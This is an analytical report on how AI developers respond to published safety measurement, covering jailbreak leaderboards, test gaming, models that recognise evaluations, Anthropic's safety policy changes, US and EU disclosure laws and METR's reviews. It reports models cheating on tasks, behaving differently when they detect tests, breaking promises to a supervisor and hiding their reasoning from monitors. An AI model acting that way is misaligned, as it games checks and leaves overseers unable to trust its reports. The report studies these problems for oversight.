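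A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that measures only refusals of harmful requests, but it would be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that avoids this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The index gives more weight to refusals. The amount of extra weight is a matter of judgement and can determine whether a cautious model ranks above a helpful one.

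Developers publish their own results when they release a model, usually in a "system card", a report on its abilities and risks. Outside testers publish leaderboards, which compare several developers' models on the same test. Leaderboards resemble PISA in that those being tested don't set the questions. But a developer can retrain a model or add a filter within weeks, while better teaching takes years to affect 15-year-olds' scores.

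### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested four leading models under almost identical conditions. It wanted to know how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way of getting each model to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The team used AI models to generate harmful requests, then selected and revised them into a set of 360, with 72 in each of five areas: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyberattacks. It then assembled 1,500 jailbreaks, ways of presenting a request to get past a model's safeguards. A program made 1,000 of them by randomly combining known elements, and an experienced specialist designed the other 500. The team tried each jailbreak on a few requests and ran only the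 promising ones on the full set. A jailbreak counted as "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among the specialist's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
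| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that for cyberattacks alone, $24 was enough to break Grok 4.5.

For the two weaker models, the result depends heavily on who designs the attacks. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 77% of the specialist's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

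Automated graders judged the responses. FAR.AI's staff graded 600 responses themselves and found that the automated graders had wrongly reported a success in 2.3% of failed attempts and missed 23.6% of real successes. At those error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would, on average, show a success rate of about 69%, which is below the test's 75% threshold, and would not count. The true numbers for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably higher. The zeros are more trustworthy, because the staff found no successful jailbreak in 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models.

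The cost in dollars is easy to understand, but it depends partly on what the developer charges for each query. A developer that doubled its prices would roughly double its score without improving any safeguard. The counts don't depend on prices, and they give the same ranking.

A model with no universal jailbreaks is not necessarily safe. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and such attacks are often more powerful. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, got much worse results for all four companies. Its investigators bypassed the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacks, as Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT,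 Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The GAO tested the platforms in spring 2026, before GPT-5.6 came out, so some safeguards may have improved since. Its summary names the four platforms but identifies their results only by letter, so readers can't tell which platform produced which plan.

FAR.AI also set a pass mark, which outside scorecards of developers lack. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks should reliably get dangerous help from a model. Some developers already defend against these attacks, which is why FAR.AI chose them, so a company can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet. The standard applies to each model separately, whereas the EU benchmarks applied to an average. This is appropriate because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok. A developer could still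 do only enough to block the listed attacks, so FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

### Did the developers with poor results improve?

xAI had fixed one weakness before the leaderboard came out. FAR.AI's specialist found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. But the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four areas, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall.

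Neither xAI nor Google seems to have replied publicly to the results, and FAR.AI does not appear to have published a second round covering their newer models. Other leaderboards give a rough idea of what happened next. F5 Labs (2026), part of a security company, publishes CASI, an index of resistance to common attacks. In July, Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 on it, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08. Grok 4.7 is third, with 93.31, in a later top ten in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

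If the index stayed the same, that is a very large improvement for a few months. The timing alone doesn't show whether xAI was responding to FAR.AI, to F5 Labs or to public criticism of Grok's sexual images, or just adding the kinds of filter its competitors already used.

Another security vendor's ranking makes the improvement look less certain. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* lists Grok as the model family most susceptible to known attacks over the past six months, a period that probably includes older versions. It also ranks Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet families third and fourth most vulnerable, while F5 Labs ranks a Sonnet and a Haiku model as the two most secure. Differences between versions may explain part of the contradiction, but a buyer who consulted only one of these leaderboards could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

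The later evidence on Google is mixed. In Gray Swan's November tests, Gemini 4 Neon was about four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to comply with a request about chemical weapons, and about twice as likely to comply with one about biological weapons. These gaps aren't comparable with the much larger one FAR.AI found between the two companies in July, because Gray Swan measures single attempts and FAR.AI measured reusable jailbreaks.

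An earlier FAR.AI test, on persuasion, allows a better comparison over time. In August 2025 it measured how often models tried to persuade users on extreme topics. On clearly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. FAR.AI later repeated the test with newer models for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried to persuade users on such topics, but Google's Gemini had got worse. All three developers could read the earlier results, so publication alone was not enough to make a developer improve. It may have helped with OpenAI and Anthropic, unless they had planned the change anyway.

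### Scores that rise with general capability

A model's safety score can rise merely because the model has become more capable overall. Ren and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) combined the results of common ability tests into one capability score for each model and found that many safety test scores rose with it. A developer could therefore present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

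Scores on tests of resistance to misuse don't seem to rise with capability now. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* ranks GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, fourth of 31 for capability but only 24th for security. In F5 Labs' later top ten, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.45, so the more capable models tended to be slightly less secure. However, those ten models are a poor sample because they all made the list for their high security scores. Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index with a chart of safety against general ability, which lets readers check the relationship for a wider range of models.

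A low correlation with capability only means that a test measures something other than capability, which could be real resistance to misuse or familiarity with the test.

### Training towards the test

Developers can block the exact attacks that a tester uses without protecting the model against similar ones. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched only the exact wording of publicly circulating jailbreaks, so they adapted most of them into new forms before testing. Hundreds of the new versions worked on Grok and Gemini. Timm and colleagues didn't compare them with the originals, so their results don't show how much the patches had improved the models' apparent safety.

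The evidence is clearer on how fast extra training can beat a public test of hacking skill. A co-founder of the security company Armadin told Axios that its AI agents had surpassed every public test within four weeks, through additional training and human expertise (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Armadin sells its own testing, so it has an interest in calling the public tests useless. These tests also measure a dangerous ability rather than safety, but a developer could train a model to refuse a public list of harmful requests in much the same way, and probably with less effort.

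Testers have responded by keeping their questions secret. Gray Swan says it does this to keep them out of training data. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its index of general ability on tests with private questions or answers. However, outsiders can't check whether secret questions are any good.

Testers can also replace their questions regularly, but scores from before and after each change are not directly comparable. When CalypsoAI, which also publishes CASI scores, introduced 10,000 new attack prompts, the average score fell by 12.5% across all the models it tested. A reader who missed the change would have thought that the whole industry had become less secure in a month. Some models may have learned to resist the old prompts, but CalypsoAI had also tailored the new attacks to particular models, which would have lowered the scores anyway.

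Before publication, FAR.AI gave developers the full report so they could fix their safeguards, including details of successful jailbreaks that it withheld from the public. This is the responsible way to handle a security flaw, but developers also learn which attacks they are likely to face in the next round of testing.

### Choosing which results to report

There is little direct evidence that developers hide bad safety results and publish good ones, partly because this would be hard to detect. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy West Point, points out that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves. FAR.AI adds that they usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which shows whether it has improved but not whether it is secure.

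The results for Grok show how a company could mislead readers with accurate but selective reporting. xAI could have announced that Grok 4.5 had eliminated all ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons, without mentioning the other four areas. It could also have reported the 63 successes from the random search and left out the specialist's 385. Nothing suggests that xAI did either.

A model's score can also depend on whether safety filters are on during the test. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the company has added. It tests downloadable models without separate safety filters, because an attacker who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. The developer of a downloadable model could get a better score by testing with the filters on, but that score would be correct only for its own website, not for the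 copies other people run.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* recommends that testers publish each model's results under both of the conditions it compares, and manually review any model whose rates differ by more than 15 percentage points between the two. Cisco sells security products and runs its own leaderboard, but the proposal would be useful regardless of who made it.

Outside testers also choose what to measure, sometimes with help from those they measure. Artificial Analysis asked industry partners which harms concerned them most. It developed the underlying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from other companies, including AI21. All three of these companies build models. European governments had a similar role when their experts helped to define the education indicators. The first Safety Index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which is a sensible place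 to start, but it leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, so a model could top the ranking while manipulating its users.

Developers do sometimes publish unflattering results, and several of these concern whether their own tests can be trusted.

### Models that recognise a test

In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. The models may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In earlier work with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, OpenAI wrote that this awareness had already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

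The ability to recognise safety tests has spread quickly among AI models. Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported a recognition rate of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. He also reported that suppressing this awareness led to more covert harmful behaviour, while adding it led to less. Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

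Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a recent example. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave the model a task it could complete by cheating, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a test of how agents behave.

| Model | Runs with cheating, no extra line | Runs with cheating, line added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
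| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, although it hardly cheated in most of the environments that peralice's group had built to tempt models. The results from those environments had at first looked like a real advance in honesty. The author did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and later toned down the post's title, so the exact numbers matter less than the contrast between the two versions.

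That contrast makes other low cheating rates harder to interpret. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates in Gray Swan's test ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven models with the lowest rates. Those models may be more honest, better at noticing a test, or both. According to *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in July 2026 that all five models it evaluated had cheated.

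In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers from Apollo and OpenAI tested how a model's behavior depends on how it thinks it will be graded. They took two copies of a late training version of OpenAI's o3 and trained them on documents with opposite claims about the grader. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task even by lying, and the other that it rewarded honesty. Both copies then promised a supervisor not to edit a file that they had to edit to finish the task. The first copy broke its promise in 87% of runs and the second in 9%. A developer that saw only the second copy's result would have thought the model trustworthy.

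Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models studied made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for models that often guessed wrongly what the test was for. Part of the gap could also exist because the test situations were harder, since it is difficult to match them exactly with real ones.

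The researchers' experiment avoids that problem because the tasks stayed the same. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised the score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. This fits the result for Fable 5.2, since peralice's extra line revealed that the test was about behaviour. A model that knows it is in a test but thinks the test is about programming speed may well ignore a warning that it would respect in real work. Test recognition can therefore distort a score in either direction, and the size of the error probably varies between models.

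Measuring how often models recognise tests is also getting harder. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and mentioned it less often. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. If so, a drop in mentions is weak evidence that models recognise fewer tests.

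OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations with a recent model, then has the new model continue them from the same starting point. These conversations should look much more natural than invented ones, but they may contain hardly any rare or extreme requests. Outside testers can't repeat the exercise unless a developer gives them access to its records.

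### When test results changed a release

The best examples of test results delaying a model's release come from tests of dangerous abilities, mostly by or for the US government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at first so that the government could assess its capabilities. The government cleared the model on 26 June, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Officials had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking skills. Early in 2026, Anthropic had also decided on its own not to release its latest Mythos model to the public, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

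In these cases, people with access to the model or to unpublished results made the decision before any public ranking appeared. Public leaderboards usually test a model after its release, when the developer can only repair or withdraw it.

Repairs are more common, though it is hard to say how many follow from a published score. FAR.AI says in *Model Evaluation* that its tests before and after release have helped several developers improve their safeguards, but it does not name them there. In a July 2026 edition of F5 Labs' leaderboards, GPT-5.5, an existing model, rose from 65.35 to 78.47 points in one round, while two other models rose by only 1.35 and 3.55. A change in the test would probably have raised all three scores similarly, so OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards around the model without changing its name.

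FAR.AI's leaderboard played no part in the success of the models that did best on it. Anthropic introduced layered filters in May 2025 and OpenAI did the same in July 2025, and both had been improving them for about a year when FAR.AI ran its tests. The filters were public knowledge, and xAI and Google could have built similar ones long before anyone published a price for breaking their models.

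## Dated promises and required safety reports

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for a summit in Paris the following February. This is the agreement among developers that most resembles the EU benchmarks, because it set a shared goal and a public deadline with no penalty for missing it. But the promise applied to each company separately, so an average could not conceal one company's failure to keep it.

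### Who met the Paris deadline

The companies made the promise, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to state the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. Four more companies joined later. The UK government last changed the list of signatories in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began.

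Ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims.

| First framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| After the Seoul summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
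| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Three companies had a framework before they promised one. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published just before the Paris summit, cites a framework from December 2023. The deadline probably influenced some of the other nine, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in early February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August.

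Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* named Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu among the original signatories in 2024, but they are missing from METR's list. IBM's absence is surprising because it had the highest score on the Transparency Index in the same month. It may have thought its fairly small models did not need a framework, but it had promised one.

Frameworks are easy to count but harder to judge. Each company chooses its own thresholds, much as EU governments chose their own national targets, so it can keep its promise by setting a threshold it is unlikely to reach. METR found that the frameworks have similar parts, such as tests for severe risks, protection against theft and safeguards at release. Their quality varies more, and the best one earned only a B− from the Future of Life Institute's panel in July 2026.

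### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, dates from September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 without that commitment. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps, and risk reports every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026).

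Anthropic said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

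The argument has some force, since a pause by one company does little good if its competitors carry on and take its customers. But this was also true in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when the company has something to lose by pausing. Anthropic may have expected in 2023 that other companies would make the same promise, and by 2026 it had learned that they would not. In that case, the original promise should have been conditional on others making it too.

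Critics were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by developers worthless. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the change among his complaints about Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility and had accepted other costly safety measures, including strict filters against biological weapons (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

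A company can slow down without having promised to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. That counts in Anthropic's favour. But a voluntary slowdown lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and outsiders have no agreed threshold for judging whether it came too late or ended too soon.

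The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the limit on development that Anthropic had accepted in Seoul. No official body decides whether a signatory has broken its commitments. The other companies at the top of the Safety Index had retreated too.

Anthropic's version history lists three more versions of its policy between April and May 2026, as many as in the whole period from the first version to February 2026. Each comes with a marked-up copy that shows every change. This is better than the Commission's unmarked break in the Austrian figures, but a reader still has to compare several documents to find out which promises remain.

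### What the law now requires

Voluntary frameworks became the basis for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares these rules up to June 2026, finds that the more demanding American bills failed, while modest ones that follow industry practice passed. Developers thus had a good deal of influence over the standards that now apply to them, even where they did not write the laws.

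| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Safety framework; safety report on each covered model | Safety framework; transparency report on each new model; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework; reports on incidents |
| Timing | Framework reviewed yearly; model report by release, then every six months for the most capable models | Framework reviewed yearly; transparency report by release; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Framework reviewed yearly |
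| Who receives them | EU AI Office | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents and summaries | The public; a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General |
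| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but they must comply with the AI Act. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, while a company that refuses, as Meta did, has to show this in some other way. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. It is a weak source of public indicators because the full reports go to the AI Office, and companies have to publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce a risk. The AI Office may therefore receive a lot of information that nobody else can compare.

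SB 53 requires companies to disclose more. Its main duties apply to companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). If such a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so a company can perhaps treat weakening a promise as a minor edit. The company can also propose its own timetable for the summaries of internal risks (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

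The fines under SB 53 are small for companies of this size. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, gives the maximum for one violation as $1 million. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover, and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the larger company would be $300 million. A company that broke SB 53 many times could pay more, and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

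SB 53 also allows the state to fine a company that does not follow its own framework. This makes promises enforceable, but gives companies a reason to promise less. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law. Calvin complained that this document was weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contained nothing binding about internal use of models. Amodei again cited flexibility. The law requires a framework to describe how the company manages risks from internal use, but does not require the description to include a commitment. The EU's funding rules on early school leaving had the same weakness.

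Nobody routinely audits these documents in California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that was vetoed, would have required audits, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026). The analysis concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" but not verified compliance. It was published ten days after the law took effect, so it assesses the law's text, not companies' behaviour. The state's first annual incident reports are due from January 2027 and will be anonymised, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). They may show how many incidents companies reported, but readers will not be able to compare companies by name, the kind of comparison that made the Monitor uncomfortable for governments.

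### Risk reports on a schedule

Anthropic's risk reports contain far more detail than SB 53 requires. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August, covers February to July and is 186 pages long. It deals with three dangers: models that act against their developer's intentions ("misalignment"), models that automate research, and models that help with chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. It also raised its earlier rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons after finding that a filter had left a gap for eleven months without anyone noticing. A company that only wanted to look good would probably not have published this. Anthropic also disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources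 had once run without monitoring or restrictions, one of several admissions that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The two reports are not fully comparable, however. Between them, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and its rules on which dates a report covers and what the company may redact. Anthropic lists these changes near the beginning of the later report, but readers cannot tell what the August ratings would have been under the February rules, because Anthropic would have to apply both sets of rules to the same models.

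"Low" is also a judgement. Two careful people could read the same 186 pages and disagree about whether a risk is low or moderate, whereas an early leaving rate of 10.2% means the same thing to anyone who knows the definition. Cotra complains more broadly that developers do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify or disprove, and adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An outside reviewer therefore has to examine the argument as well as the facts.

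### How METR reviewed the August report

Anthropic's case on misalignment has eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. The third is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others cover misalignment that appears only in certain situations and the safeguards that would limit the damage.

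Anthropic supports the third claim with four kinds of evidence, which come from experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an examination of the training process, and tests of the finished models. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are supposed to justify "very unlikely". That works only if they are fairly independent. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of hidden misalignment started at 50% and each kind of evidence cut the odds to a third, four independent kinds would reduce the chance to about 1%. If all four had the same blind spot and so amounted to one, it would still be 25%. Anthropic itself lists one possible blind spot, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

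METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October 2026. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

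This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable of great harm, it will rise as they improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same. Leaving out the examples is the clearest sign of selective disclosure among these reports, although Anthropic may have had good security reasons for doing so.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

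METR had reached similar verdicts before.

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low risk | Agrees | Several claims are weak |
| May 2026, automated research | Very low risk | Agrees | The evidence is inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low risk | Agrees, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
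| November 2026, automated research | Low risk | Agrees | The models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

In the May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey on how useful its model was for research. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and its wording. It would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field of research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed, so the review seems to have improved the report. Five months later, however, METR was still criticising the quality of Anthropic's evidence, on a different section.

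The November finding is the most serious in practice. Anthropic uses an early warning threshold to notice when its models are beginning to automate AI research, before the danger becomes great. The threshold is little use if the company and its reviewer cannot agree on whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already done so by 15 July.

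### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. METR can examine that material and publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside evaluators.

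For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had already assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. This is closer to how PISA works than a company's own report is, because one outside group examined all four companies, although they had chosen to take part.

The new access informed METR much more than it informed readers, who have to rely more on an evaluator's judgement when it learns more from confidential data. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted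 material, and it added a table of what it could and could not discuss. In the October review, by contrast, METR had seen much less and Anthropic had redacted nothing.

That makes METR's independence more important. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. But few people outside the industry have the skills for this work, and METR has repeatedly published criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred not to see.

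Gyges' objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors get their powers from the law, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's powers whenever it chooses.

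## Where the European pattern fits AI developers and where it does not

The education targets suggest six predictions about what AI developers will do when others publish figures about them. The evidence so far supports three, contradicts one and part of another, and leaves one untested. Anyone making these predictions now already knows most of the AI results, so they are not strictly forecasts.

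| Prediction | European evidence | AI evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap disclosure rises first | Governments began to supply data on study abroad, though study abroad itself may not have grown much | In 2024 companies made new disclosures on 16.6 indicators each on average, some as simple as stating that they had used no human labour | Supported |
| Those below a threshold speed up and those above it slow down | Growth in tertiary attainment slowed in countries above 40% and sped up in those below | Scorecards set no threshold, and FAR.AI has published only one round of results against its own | Untested |
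| Definitions change in ways that improve the figures | A new classification added about 11 points to Austria's tertiary rate | The Stanford team rewrote 91 of its 100 indicators, and seven of nine returning companies lost points | Contradicted for outside scorecards, untested for companies' own measures |
| Results that outsiders measure improve least | PISA results got worse while early leaving and tertiary attainment improved | Grok's score on one outside security index rose from 16 to 93 within months | Contradicted |
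| Missed or unmeasurable indicators are replaced | Ministers replaced the adult learning measure and dropped two other targets | Four leading developers weakened or dropped their pledges to pause | Supported, on thin evidence |
| Those measured resist new indicators | Ministers refused a language target, and in 2018 governments wanted no new benchmarks | The share of companies reporting to the Transparency Index fell from 74% to 30% when most of its questions changed | Supported |

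The European pattern fits AI developers best on disclosure. A safety framework is a fairly small burden for a company, since it chooses its own thresholds, whereas a pause in development could be a large one. The leading companies kept their frameworks and weakened their commitments to pause. But companies do not always keep disclosing, even when it is easy. Meta, for example, published no technical report for the model that the Transparency Index scored in 2025.

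The threshold effect is doubtful even in Europe. According to the European Commission, it is clearest among men. In countries that were below 40% in 2009, the yearly rise in men's tertiary attainment increased from 0.5 points to 0.9, while in countries above 40% it fell from 1.0 point to less than half a point. But the countries above 40% may have slowed because they had less room to grow, and the EU average kept rising at the same pace after it passed the target. The two AI developers with the lowest grades in the first Safety Index had no target to reach, and they moved in opposite directions, with Meta going up and xAI down.

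Whether a new definition makes the reported figures look better seems to depend on whether those who write it benefit from better figures. Austria's education ministry had an interest in how its diplomas were classified, but the Stanford team gained nothing from higher scores. Developers write the definitions in their own risk reports, and Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research between two of its reports. Its rating of that risk still got worse, from "very low" to "low", contrary to what this pattern would suggest. But only Anthropic could work out what the rating would have been under the old thresholds.

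The prediction about outside measurement fails because developers can change a model much faster than schools can improve their teaching. Part of the rise in Grok's score may reflect familiarity with the attacks or a change in the index. US government investigators also got attack plans from all four AI platforms they tried, so the high scores do not prove that the models are safe. A stricter test would compare outside scores with developers' own results over the same period, but developers set the standards for their own results.

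The EU missed or could not calculate six of its seven targets. In 2021 ministers kept two of the six on the same definition, made the pre-school target harder, and replaced or dropped the other three. They also changed the one target the EU had met, which now covers 25 to 34-year-olds instead of 30 to 34-year-olds. The European Commission gives its new level as 45% by 2030. AI developers went further in one respect, because they weakened their pledges to pause even though no one had yet established that a company had broken one.

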